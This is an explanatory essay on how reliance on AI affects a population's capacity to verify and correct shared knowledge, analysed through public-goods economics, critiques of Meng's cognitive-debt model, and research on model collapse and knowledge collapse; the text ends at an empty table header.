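# How individual reliance on AI affects society's capacity to verify and correct shared knowledge

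## What verification capacity is and when it counts as a public good

Verification capacity is a population's ability to detect and correct errors in the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and in the knowledge its members share. It depends on unaided skill, meaning what a person can reason out, check and teach without AI. Chatbots and coding assistants now do much of the work through which people used to build and keep that skill. Someone who delegates this work saves time immediately, but other people may lose a little because they also relied on that person's ability to spot mistakes. The economics of public goods is the usual framework for analyzing how much they lose and whether anyone has an incentive to prevent it.

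In 2010 the programmer Andreas Lundblad answered a question on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for software developers. The question asked how to convert a byte count into a readable form, so that 123,456,789 becomes "123.5 MB". *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects* (Baltes and Diehl, 2018) matched Java code from the site against public software projects and found that Lundblad's snippet was the most copied. A copy was also in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java. But the code wrongly returned "1000.0 kB" for 999,999 bytes, instead of "1.0 MB". *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!* (Lundblad, 2019) reports that all 22 answers to the question had this fault or a variation of it. The article explains the cause, works out the exact threshold at which the unit should change (999,950 bytes), addresses another fault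 that appears only with very large numbers, and gives corrected code.

Suppose a programmer meets the same fault today and pastes the function into a chatbot. The chatbot may well repair it in seconds. The programmer's own software then works, the conversation stays private, and thousands of other copies go on printing "1000.0 kB". (Posts on Stack Overflow have fallen since chatbots arrived, so this is not an idle supposition.)

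*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026), a theoretical paper that calls unaided skill "cognitive capital", lists three things a skilled population does for everyone in it: scrutinising AI outputs, training the next generation, and correcting errors in shared knowledge. Lundblad's article has something of each, although no AI was involved. Someone had to notice that "1000.0 kB" broke the rule. A reader who follows the explanation learns how computers round large numbers and could find the next fault of this kind alone. Anyone can use the corrected code. The programmer with the chatbot exercised scrutiny by noticing that something was wrong, but taught nobody and left the public page unchanged.

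That programmer failed to tell others why this method of formatting goes wrong just below each change of unit. This is general knowledge, meaning knowledge useful to a whole community. Context-specific knowledge, such as which files in the programmer's own project call the faulty function, is of little use to anyone else.

### What passes the two tests

Economists usually call something a public good if it is non-rival and non-excludable, two conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry traces to Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave. A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves no less for others, which is true of a symphony but not of a grain of rice. It is non-excludable if nobody can easily shut others out, as with a streetlight that shines on the neighbours whether or not they helped to pay for it. "Checking" covers several different things, and not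 all of them meet both conditions.

When a bank pays an engineer to audit its payment software, the audit is a private good, because the engineer can't spend the same hour on another client's code and a client who doesn't pay gets no audit. If the engineer instead writes up common faults and sells the write-up to subscribers, many people can read it at no extra cost, but the seller can still exclude those who don't pay. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, calls this combination a "club good".

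A published correction passes both tests. In *Knowledge as a Global Public Good*, Stiglitz gives the example of a mathematical theorem. Someone who teaches it still has it, and anyone can build on it once it is in print. Stiglitz adds that using free knowledge can still take resources, as fetching water from a public lake does. For copied code, finding a correction can take considerable effort. Baltes and Diehl estimate that at most a quarter of the snippets copied from Stack Overflow carry the attribution that the site's licence requires. Without attribution, the owner of a copy has no link back to the page where a correction might appear.

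The continued presence of people with the skill to check others' work is harder to classify. Their skill looks private because it belongs to individuals and earns them a wage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a distinction for education that helps here. An engineering degree from MIT is a private good, but the benefits of living among educated people reach everyone, even those who never studied. Similarly, someone who cannot read code benefits from software that competent strangers have checked. Nobody can exclude that person from the benefit, and enjoying it leaves no less for the next user. Meng's description of society's verification capacity as a public good therefore fits the presence of skilled people in a population, but not any one person's skill, and still less that person's working hours.

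The presence of people who can check claims benefits one person without reducing the benefit to others only while those checkers have time to spare. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) describes how new research papers create demand for checking faster than researchers can meet it, so that unresolved claims accumulate as "verification debt". Once that happens, checking one claim leaves less time for others.

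An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the chooser. Every public good produces externalities, but so do many private goods. The bank's audit, for example, also protects people at other banks who receive its payments. The externality of unaided skill is its social value minus its private value. The private value is what an additional unit of skill is worth to the person who holds it, in wages, in independence when the AI fails, and perhaps in pride. The social value is what that unit is worth to everyone, including the holder. A person deciding whether to keep in practice weighs the private value against the effort, while the rest of the social value goes to people who have no part in the decision.

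### Free riding on other people's checks

Suppose two firms use the same code library. An audit of it would cost 150 and be worth 100 to each firm (the figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a radio station). If the firms split the cost, each gains 25. If only one pays, it loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, neither gains anything. Each firm is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so the audit doesn't happen, even though both would be better off splitting the cost. Taking a benefit while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding.

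*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes a version of the problem in which trading reveals the information. Traders can buy a risky asset whose return has one part that nobody can foresee and another that they can pay to learn about. Those who pay buy when the news is good and sell when it is bad. This moves the price, from which traders who paid nothing can infer some of the information. As more traders pay, the price reveals more and the advantage of paying shrinks. Traders stop paying once the informed and uninformed do equally well.

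Random variation in the supply of the asset blurs the price, and the whole arrangement depends on that blur. Without it the price would reveal everything, each informed trader could stop paying and do just as well, and so nobody would pay. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and (provided *c* is not too high) it is worth somebody's while to start. No stable outcome exists. With some blur there is one, and in it the share of the learnable news that stays hidden is

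$$1-\rho^2=\frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the price and the news, *a* is the traders' aversion to risk and *n* measures how much the news tells a trader about the return. Dearer information means more of it stays hidden. The amount of blur does not appear in the formula at all, because a more blurred price draws in more people willing to pay, and the two effects cancel exactly.

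Much of this also applies if we replace the price with a well-kept public page. The more reliable the page is, the less any reader gains by checking it, so in a community where everyone can trust everything, nobody has a selfish reason to check. How far this goes depends on people's effort elasticity, which is how strongly they cut their learning effort when its reward falls. The analogy is weaker when people have other rewards. A trader's only return is profit from knowing something others don't, but Lundblad writes that he was "chasing reputation on Stack Overflow", and reputation goes to the person who answers, however many others read the answer for free. The model also doesn't imply that more checking is always better, since Grossman and Stiglitz explicitly leave the social benefits of information open.

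### When one good checker is enough

The harm from a decline in skill depends on how individual contributions combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished different ways this can happen. Here, $x_i$ is what person *i* contributes and *X* is what the community gets.

For a summation good, $X=\sum x_i$. Working through a backlog of research claims is roughly like this, as each further hour of competent checking clears a few more. For a best-shot good, $X=\max x_i$, so only the best contribution counts. Finding the fault in a famous piece of code is an example, because one person who understands it and publishes the explanation does the job for everybody. For a weakest-link good, $X=\min x_i$. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's example of a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke and the sea comes in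 over the lowest stretch.

Now take ten programmers, each with a skill of 10, and let some of them get worse.

| Skill of the ten | Average | Summation | Best-shot | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Nine fall to 4, one stays at 10 | 4.6 | 46 | 10 | 4 |
| Nine stay at 10, one falls to 0 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Anyone who argues that society is losing its ability to correct itself because people are getting worse at verification has to establish which kind of public good is at stake. Average skill can fall by more than half without harming a best-shot good, which depends on the most capable contributor, while a weakest-link good, which depends on the least capable, can disappear even if the average barely changes.

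Verification often mixes these types. Hirshleifer's later correction, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), gives a formula for cases between summation and weakest-link, which ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives the lower ones more weight. The byte-count code is a different mixture. Finding the fault was a best-shot task, but fixing it means changing every copy, and each copy needs someone who can tell that it needs changing. Legal work is similar. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice* (2025), public defenders (lawyers for people who cannot afford one) state that they would always check the citations in AI output. A skilled checker in another office doesn't help a client whose own lawyer has missed an invented case, and one bad citation may be enough to discredit the others in the same filing.

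Best-shot goods are less safe than they appear in the table, because they invite the most free riding. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the three kinds to computer systems. He finds that under both the best-shot and summation rules, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work. When identical users join a summation system, their total effort stays the same, although the total that would be best for the group keeps rising. Under the weakest-link rule nobody gains by shirking, because the shirker suffers the failure too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with people who contributed in turn, and strongly confirmed that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. They also note that people generally free ride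 far less than the traditional theory predicts.

Lundblad's answer had over a thousand upvotes and hundreds of thousands of readers. An early mix-up between two systems of units was corrected quickly, but the rounding fault was still there nine years later. This is only one anecdote, but it is what we would expect if many readers can check an answer and each assumes that somebody already has.

Weakest-link goods may be less fragile than they look. Brooks points out that a nervous islander can build a dyke all the way around his own land. On a square island with two owners, he then builds three sides instead of two and his neighbour builds two more, so they build five sides when four would have protected both. Similarly, a firm that distrusts everyone else's checking can re-check all the outside code it uses. This keeps the firm safe but duplicates work that others are doing.

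### How skill goes missing

Using AI does not in itself reduce anyone's skill. Reliance means using AI in place of one's own reasoning, and Meng measures it as the fraction of demanding steps that a person hands over. Someone who uses AI only as a tutor or critic, and still has to do the reasoning, scores zero however many hours they spend with it. A programmer who asks a chatbot for repaired code is relying on it, while one who asks for a hint, finds the fault and then has the chatbot look for flaws in the repair may come away knowing more. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, draw a similar line between unguided use and use designed to support learning. They also point out that reliance may erode the expertise people need to supervise AI.

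People who have the skill to check a claim do not always use it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, can affect people who would have seen the error had they looked. One of the public defenders expected lawyers who were short of time to accept AI output without checking it, and so wanted a rule requiring human checks.

People can lack a skill because they lost it or because they never learned it. Deskilling is the loss of a skill one had, as when an experienced programmer stops reading code closely and after some years no longer can. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire the skill at all. The same public defender worried about a generation of lawyers and students who have "lost the ability to think creatively on their own", but a student who relied on AI from the first week of law school has not lost anything, so testing that student before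 and after will not show a decline. Never-skilling also threatens best-shot goods. One excellent checker may be enough for a whole community, but that checker will retire, and any replacement must once have been a beginner who learned the skill. If beginners stop learning and experienced people leave, the extreme outcome is knowledge collapse, a long-run state in which a community's stock of general knowledge has vanished.

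## A model of the gap between the private and the social value of skill

Meng's *Cognitive Debt* models this problem mathematically. In each period, people choose how much of their reasoning to hand to AI. The model compares their choice with that of a planner who cares about everyone, and derives a tax from the difference. The account of individual choice is fairly sound, but the tax, where verification capacity ought to appear as a public good, has serious problems.

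### Skill, debt and the decision to delegate

Each person carries two stocks from one period to the next: unaided skill, *k*, and cognitive debt, *b*, which is reasoning the person has taken from AI without ever verifying it. A programmer who ships a function without following how it works has added to *b*. (Storey (2026), in *cognitive debt revisited*, uses the same phrase for something that belongs to a team, the gap between how its software works and what its members understand of it.) If *a* is reliance, between 0 and 1, and *x* is deliberate practice, the stocks in the next period are

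$$k'=(1-\delta)k+\ell(1-a)+\nu x,\qquad b'=(1+r_b)b+d(a)-\rho x$$

Skill fades at the rate $\delta$, and people rebuild it through the reasoning they still do themselves, $\ell(1-a)$, and through practice. Debt grows at the interest rate $r_b$ and with new reliance, $d(a)$, while practice reduces it. With the values in Meng's simulation ($\delta=0.04$, $r_b=0.10$), a neglected skill shrinks by 4% per period and a neglected debt doubles in a little over seven periods. Meng attributes the compounding to habit and competitive pressure. In the programmer's case, later code that calls the unread function could also add to it.

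Output in ordinary times is $kG(a;q)$, where *q* is the quality of the AI. Skill multiplies whatever AI contributes, so someone twice as skilled gets twice as much out of the same tool. In a crisis of severity *z* the AI contributes less, which turns $G$ into a smaller $\tilde G$, and the person also pays $\kappa zb$ for the unverified reasoning, where $\kappa$ measures exposure. Someone who puts the probability of a crisis at $\hat\pi$ chooses reliance so that

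$$k\left[(1-\hat\pi)G_a+\hat\pi\tilde G_a\right]=\beta\left[\mu_k\,\ell'(1-a)+\mu_b\,d'(a)\right]$$

The left side is the output that slightly more reliance adds today, averaged over ordinary times and crises. The right side is the later loss, because the person forgoes some learning, $\ell'$, and takes on some new debt, $d'$. The weights $\mu_k$ and $\mu_b$ are the future value to this person of a unit of skill and the future harm to them from a unit of debt, and $\beta$ discounts the future.

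A rational person therefore takes on debt because the benefit comes now, while the harm comes later, if at all, and falls partly on other people. Meng comes close to assuming that everyone takes on some debt, though, because the model treats the first bit of AI use as infinitely productive at the margin, which no finite future harm can outweigh. The more useful result is that people rely on AI more when the AI is better or they are more skilled, and less when they are more patient or more afraid of a crisis.

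Meng predicts a "reversal of fortune", in which skilled people get more from AI, so they use it more, lose skill faster, and eventually fall below people who started out behind them. The assumptions do imply that the gap narrows, but a lasting reversal is doubtful. The two groups differ only in their starting skill, and whichever is ahead relies more on AI and loses skill faster. If the groups ever changed places, the new leaders should therefore start losing their lead too, but Meng states in the appendix that the reversed gap persists. The prediction also depends on AI helping skilled people most, for which Meng cites an experiment with consultants. If AI helps less skilled people more, as Meng acknowledges, they rely on it more and lose skill faster.

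### What happens in calm periods

Let *B* and *K* be average debt and average skill in the population, and let $\Omega=B/K$ be what Meng calls cognitive leverage. The true probability of a crisis, $\Pi(\Omega,M)$, rises with leverage and with *M*, the concentration of the AI market, because people who use the same model get the same wrong answer at the same time. Nobody observes this probability, so people estimate it from experience and multiply their estimate by $1-\lambda$ after each period without a crisis. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, an estimate that starts at 0.30 (Meng's starting value) falls to about 0.10 after ten such periods.

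The expected cost of debt falls with it, because in the long run

$$\mu_b=\frac{\hat\pi\,\kappa\,\bar z}{1-\beta(1+r_b)}$$

where $\bar z$ is the average severity of a crisis. Halve the perceived risk and debt seems half as costly. People then rely on AI more, debt grows relative to skill, and the true risk climbs while the perceived risk sinks. At some point the two cross. Before that date people were too cautious, and after it they are not cautious enough.

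Meng calls this a cognitive Minsky moment, after the economist Hyman Minsky. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) sorts borrowers into three types. Hedge borrowers can meet all their payments out of income, speculative borrowers can pay the interest but must keep renewing the loan, and Ponzi borrowers must borrow or sell assets even to pay the interest. Long prosperity moves an economy from mostly hedge finance towards the other two. Meng uses the same labels but separates the categories at fixed leverage levels of 0.5 and 1.2, which is cruder, since Minsky's categories depend on whether income covers payments. In Minsky's account, bankers also read a borrower's profit forecasts sceptically and can refuse the loan, whereas cognitive debt has no lender who could limit it this way.

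Meng's result probably doesn't depend on the model's crude rule for how people form beliefs. Meng concedes that someone who could work out leverage from the data would not necessarily grow more confident in quiet times. Guzman and Howitt (2015), in *Learning, Expectations, and the Financial Instability Hypothesis*, similarly find Minsky's original theory consistent with people who learn from experience but not with people who have full information and use it rationally. But learning from experience can still be rational. Bhattacharya, Goodhart and colleagues (2015), in *A reconsideration of Minsky's financial instability hypothesis*, describe investors who update rationally during good times, become more optimistic, and borrow more. With a better updating rule, reliance in Meng's model could probably still rise in calm periods, as long as people cannot see leverage directly. The equivalent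 assumption seems safe for skill, because people don't publish lists of what they never checked the way banks publish balance sheets.

The proof has larger gaps than the beliefs do. When Meng shows that leverage must rise, practice drops out of both equations. People then have no way to reduce their debt, so in that version it would keep compounding even if everyone stopped using AI. The proof also omits an effect, implied by Meng's own results, that would slow the rise in leverage. As people lose skill, AI becomes less productive for them, so they should use less of it. The simulation that illustrates the crossing also breaks one of the theory's conditions. Meng notes that the formula for $\mu_b$ makes sense only if $\beta(1+r_b)$ is below 1, but the simulation sets $\beta=0.95$ and $r_b=0.10$, which gives 1.045 and a negative cost of debt. The idea that danger rises in quiet times is a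 reasonable conjecture, but Meng has not proved it in general.

Meng shows why people may rely more on AI after a crisis instead of going back to doing more of their own reasoning. Suppose an employer requires an output of 10 and a worker with a skill of 2 has been meeting the target with $G=5$. If the worker's skill has slipped to 1.8 by the end of the crisis, $G$ must rise to about 5.6, and the quickest way to raise it is to use more AI. Relearning would also help, but not before the next deadline. Meng calls this the false-correction loop. It requires that the output target is binding and that any extra practice reduces debt by less than the extra reliance adds. Under those conditions, each crisis leaves people more exposed to the next one.

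### One person's skill and everyone's losses

Verification capacity enters the model as $V(K)=K^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that each further unit of average skill adds a little less than the one before. The expected loss from a crisis is

$$L=\Pi(\Omega,M)\cdot\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\;zB-V(K)\}\big]$$

A society that can catch all the bad reasoning a crisis exposes loses nothing, and otherwise it loses whatever exceeds its capacity to check.

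Take $\alpha=0.5$ and $B=1.2$, set the shock *z* and the exposure $\kappa$ to 1, and suppose that a crisis has arrived. In a population of 1,000 people who all start with a skill of 1:

| Who cuts their skill by 19% | Average skill | Verification capacity | Loss per head | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 200 |
| One person | 0.99981 | 0.999905 | 0.200095 | 200.095 |
| Everyone | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 300 |

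When one person cuts back, the total loss rises by about 0.095. That person bears a thousandth of the increase, and the other 999 people bear the rest. If all 1,000 reason the same way, each loses 0.1, roughly a thousand times the loss each one took into account.

This is the free-rider problem from the engineers' shared audit, in a larger group. But the table leaves out the person's own stake, which can be much bigger. If we set $G$ to 1, someone who gives up 0.19 units of skill also gives up 0.19 units of output in every ordinary period. Others lose 0.095, but only in a crisis. If a crisis has a 10% chance in any period, the expected harm to others is about 0.0095, a twentieth of the person's own loss. On these numbers, the private value of skill is about 95% of its social value, and people would underinvest only slightly unless their effort elasticity was very high. If the exposure $\kappa$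 were 20 instead of 1, the expected harm to others would be as large as the private loss. We can't tell from the paper which case is closer to the truth, because Meng doesn't calibrate the model to any data.

The form of $V(K)$ matters just as much. Meng makes it depend on average skill, which treats verification as a summation good. With the same numbers, society would lose nothing from one person's cut in skill if verification were a best-shot good, and 100 if it were a weakest-link good.

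Meng also argues that losses accelerate as leverage rises, so a society with high leverage should care far more about a little extra debt than one with low leverage. This is right near the threshold where losses begin. Meng claims in the appendix that it can hold at every level of leverage, but the calculation contains a sign error. The probability of a crisis can't exceed 1, so it can't keep accelerating as leverage rises.

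### The tax and the cognitive reserve

Meng identifies three externalities. People who rely more on AI raise leverage and so make a crisis more likely for everyone (systemic risk). They let their skill decline and so reduce the population's verification capacity (the public good). They also produce more, which raises the standard that employers hold others to (the arms race). Meng concludes that people rely on AI more than a planner would want, and proposes a Pigouvian tax, meaning a tax equal to the harm that a choice does to others:

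$$\tau=\underbrace{\beta\,\Pi_\Omega\frac{\partial\Omega}{\partial A}L^{\text{cond}}}_{\text{systemic risk}}+\underbrace{\beta(\mu_k^P-\mu_k^D)\,\ell'(1-A)}_{\text{public good}}+\underbrace{\chi K G_a(A;q)}_{\text{arms race}}$$

*A* is average reliance, $L^{\text{cond}}$ is the loss if a crisis does occur, and $\chi$ is the penalty for falling behind the standard.

In the public-good term, $\ell'(1-A)$ is the amount of skill forgone per extra unit of reliance, because more reliance means less learning. A unit of that skill is worth $\mu_k^P$ to the planner and $\mu_k^D$ to the person who holds it. The person already accounts for the private value, so the tax should cover only the difference, discounted by $\beta$ because the loss comes a period later. For example, if a unit of skill is worth 12 to society and 10 to its holder, and an extra unit of reliance reduces skill by half a unit, the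 charge with $\beta=0.95$ is $0.95\times2\times0.5=0.95$.

Since leverage builds up in quiet times, the tax should be highest when nothing seems to be wrong. Meng compares this with bank regulation, where supervisors can make banks hold more capital during a boom, and suggests a similar "cognitive reserve requirement" that would stop anyone's ratio of skill to debt from falling below a set minimum. If leverage were capped at 1.2, a person with a skill of 1 and a debt of 1.2 would be at the limit. If their skill fell to 0.81, they would have to reduce their debt to about 0.97 by practising or delegating less.

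A regulator could estimate *k* with an exam taken without AI, which Meng also recommends for the professions. Measuring *b*, a stock of things that people have not checked, seems much harder. A levy on AI use would be simpler, but students who use a chatbot as a tutor would pay it as well as those who have it write their essays. Meng distinguishes the two by whether the interaction leaves the person better able to do the task unaided, which a regulator can't tell from the amount of use.

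### Where the tax goes wrong

The public-good term depends entirely on skill being worth more to the planner than to its holder. Meng asserts this and attributes it to verification capacity, but does not derive it. Verification capacity does not appear in the planner's objective, which is total output minus the cost of practice and, in a crisis, minus $\kappa zB$. In the example above, $\kappa zB$ is 1.2 per head whether average skill is 1 or 0.81, and checking does not reduce it.

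In the planner's problem, one person's skill benefits others in only two ways, by making a crisis less likely and by helping to maintain the quality of AI. The systemic-risk term already covers the likelihood of a crisis. Leverage is debt divided by skill, so losing skill raises leverage, and the tax charges for that increase. The public-good term's price for skill is higher than the private price largely because skill prevents crises, so if that term also charges for the lost skill, people pay twice for the same harm.

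It is also not obvious that the planner values skill more than individuals do. The formula in Meng's appendix makes the private value of a unit of skill proportional to $(1-\hat\pi)G+\hat\pi\tilde G$. Because skill multiplies what AI contributes, and AI contributes less in a crisis, skill is worth less to its holder when AI fails. This is odd, since independence from a failing AI is one of the better reasons for keeping a skill. It also works against Meng's conclusion. Suppose $G=1$ and $\tilde G=0.6$, and that people put the risk of a crisis at 4% when it is really 20%. They value skill at 0.984, while the planner, using the true risk, values the same output at 0.92. The benefits to others must exceed that difference before the gap becomes positive.

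The appendix also gives a different public-good term, $\beta\mu_k\ell'(1-A)$, which charges for the full value of the skill instead of only the part that goes to others. In the example with values of 12 and 10, the charge would be 5.70 or 4.75, depending on which value $\mu_k$ stands for, compared with 0.95 in the main text. The main text is right to use the gap between the two values, which avoids charging people for what they already take into account.

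The arms-race term has a fault similar to that of the public-good term. People in the model incur a penalty only if their output is below average, and in the equilibrium that Meng solves they are all alike, so nobody incurs it. Meng acknowledges this and works out individual choices as though the penalty were zero. If everyone relies on AI a little more, everyone's output rises together and there is still no penalty. Real workplaces may well have such a race, but in this version of the model it creates no penalty for the tax to correct.

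*Cognitive Debt* describes the externality clearly, but its formula doesn't measure it. Most of the model's problems look fixable. If the planner's crisis losses were $zB-V(K)$ instead of $zB$, skill would have the kind of external value that the table calculates, and the paper could derive the gap instead of asserting it. The model would still have to avoid counting the same loss again in the systemic-risk term.

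### Does AI get worse when people stop checking it?

The other way one person's skill affects everyone else's welfare is through the quality of AI. In Meng's model this quality declines during the calm period, an assumption that draws on research into model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of AI models pollutes the training data of the next. In the early stage, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In the late stage, its output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

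The main cause is sampling. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions some unusual fact, and each new model trains on 1,000 sentences from its predecessor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. When that happens, the new model doesn't learn the fact and can't pass it on, so every later model lacks it too. Errors also arise when a model is too simple to fit the data or the training method is imperfect.

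Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on text from Wikipedia, and then fine-tuning each later version on text that the previous one had produced. The first version had a perplexity of 34, where a lower score means the model predicts real text better. Later versions scored 20 to 28 points worse when none of the original text was kept, but only slightly worse when a random 10% of it was mixed in at each step.

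That second result anticipates much of the later debate. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most earlier experiments discarded the old data at each step, whereas on the internet new text is added to the old. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories both ways. The models got steadily worse when the data was replaced, but not when it accumulated. They also proved why for a simple linear model. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, generation *i* adds an amount proportional to $1/i^2$, so the total stays bounded, because the sum $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ never reaches 1.65. Even with accumulation, a model that generated faces slowly got worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

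Other results are gloomier. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that if as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, larger and larger training sets can stop improving a model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the word "collapse" covers several things. An error that stays within bounds, as in the accumulation experiments, may still be an error that more data can't reduce. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers and counted eight definitions, some of which give opposite verdicts on the same graph. They consider a catastrophic decline unlikely under realistic conditions but expect models to lose some rare material. (Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments,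 so this is not a neutral referee.)

We can't determine from theory alone how fast this happens. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. The best large-scale evidence is in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for which Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on AI-written textbooks gave notably worse results. The researchers studied only one generation of models, so they could not test whether errors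 build up over several.

The loss of rare material matters more to Meng's argument than a general decline in AI quality. A general decline would slow the build-up of debt because people rely less on worse AI, whereas reliance grows faster if AI keeps improving. The loss of rare material matters because corrections are often rare. Lundblad's correction, for example, is a single page, while there are thousands of copies of the faulty code.

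Developers can also use a verifier to filter their training data. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained a model on its own output after an outside verifier had removed the bad samples. They began with an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of filtering by a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 scored 17.56. Without a filter the images degraded badly, and with weaker verifiers the gains stopped early or reversed. In the linear case, they proved that the model converges to the verifier's own estimate, including its errors.

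So if the people who filter training data become worse at it, later models will inherit their errors. This supports Meng's link between human skill and AI quality better than model collapse does, but it ties AI quality to the skill of the people who filter the data. A developer needs a limited number of very good verifiers, and Yi and colleagues allow the verifier to be a better model instead of a person. The average skill of the whole population, which *K* measures, could therefore fall a long way before filtering got any worse.

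## The knowledge-collapse model and its critics

Meng only asserts that skill is worth more to society than to its holder. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build such a gap into their model of how people learn. Someone who works hard on their own problem also learns a little that would help other people with theirs, but isn't rewarded for that part. If AI solves the problem, the person works less and so learns less that would help others. Under some conditions, the community's general knowledge then dwindles to nothing, even though the AI's advice is as accurate as ever.

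The phrase "knowledge collapse" is older than this model. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson, who used it for a "progressive narrowing" of the information available to humans, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses it in much the same way. Peterson is concerned with a shrinking range of ideas, which resembles the loss of rare material in model collapse, while Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar are concerned with how accurately a community knows one thing that everyone needs. A community could remain accurate in this sense while its range of ideas shrank, for example if it knew the standard treatment for a disease very well but had forgotten every alternative.

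### Learning with a by-product

A doctor has to judge both how a disease works, which is general knowledge, and the condition of a particular patient, which is context-specific knowledge. Each judgement counts as right if it falls within a fixed distance of the truth. A doctor who is right only about the disease may still manage a rudimentary treatment, but in the model, one who is right only about the patient achieves nothing. The two kinds of knowledge are therefore complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is good.

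In every period a new group of people chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into learning, at a cost of $e^\alpha/\alpha$. Effort gives each of them a private signal about their own case and adds a thin public signal about the general question, which the community pools and hands on to the next group. AI provides another signal about the personal case only. Its precision (one divided by the variance of its error) is $\tau_A$. People then choose effort so that

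$$\Delta_X\,G(X)\,\lambda_I\,g(\sigma^{-2}+\lambda_I e+\tau_A)=e^{\alpha-1}$$

The left side is the reward for slightly more effort, and the right side is its cost. *X* is the community's stock of general knowledge, measured as the precision of its shared estimate, and $G(X)$ is the chance that the general judgement is right. *g* is how much a little more precision improves the personal judgement, given what the person already knew ($\sigma^{-2}$), has learned through effort ($\lambda_I e$) and has received from the AI. $\Delta_X$ is the extra value of getting both judgements right. More general knowledge raises the reward for effort, while better AI lowers it.

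The left side leaves out the benefit to other people. Each person is too small a part of the community for their contribution to affect the stock of knowledge they use, so the private value of learning excludes its entire contribution to general knowledge. In Meng's model the size of the gap depended on the numbers, whereas here the model's assumptions make the public part of the benefit external.

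The stock then changes according to

$$X_{t+1}^{-1}=\left(X_t+\lambda_G I e_t\right)^{-1}+\Sigma^2$$

where *I* is the size of the community that pools its knowledge and $\lambda_G$ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields. $\Sigma^2$ measures how far the world moves between periods, as new diseases appear and treatments change. If $\Sigma^2=1$ and nobody learns anything, a stock of 0.8 falls to 0.44 in one period, but a stock of 0.1 falls only to 0.09. Precise knowledge of a changing world goes out of date quickly, while vague knowledge has less to lose.

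### Why the threshold is four

The effort elasticity in this model is $\varepsilon=1/(\alpha-1)$, so it is 5 when $\alpha=1.2$ and 2 when $\alpha=1.5$. If the reward for learning halves, people cut their effort by 97% when the elasticity is 5 and by 75% when it is 2.

Now suppose that the stock of general knowledge is already small and falls to a quarter of its level. Two things happen:

- The effort needed to maintain the stock falls to a sixteenth, because a small stock loses about $\Sigma^2X^2$ per period.
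- The reward for effort falls by half, because the chance of getting the general judgement right grows with the square root of *X* when *X* is small.

With an elasticity of 5, halving the reward cuts effort to a thirty-second, less than the sixteenth that maintenance requires, so a stock close enough to zero keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to a quarter, and the stock recovers. At exactly 4, effort falls to the required sixteenth. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that zero knowledge is a stable outcome when the elasticity is above 4, and that below 4 any positive stock, however small, grows back to a single positive level.

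The threshold of 4 depends on the model's equations. If knowledge instead faded by a fixed share each period, as skill does in Meng's model, maintenance would fall to a quarter when the stock did, and the same argument would put the threshold at 2. An estimate of 3 for some profession would then imply safety under one model and a trap under the other.

The table compares the two elasticities in a worked example. Success requires both judgements to be right, and $\Sigma^2$, $\sigma^2$, $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_G$ are all 1, so the stock cannot exceed 1. The communities differ in size (about 39,000 and 144) so that both start with a stock of 0.80. Welfare is the chance of success minus the cost of effort, once the stock has settled at its higher level.

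| AI accuracy $\tau_A$ | Elasticity 5: stock | Elasticity 5: tipping point | Elasticity 5: welfare | Elasticity 2: stock | Elasticity 2: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
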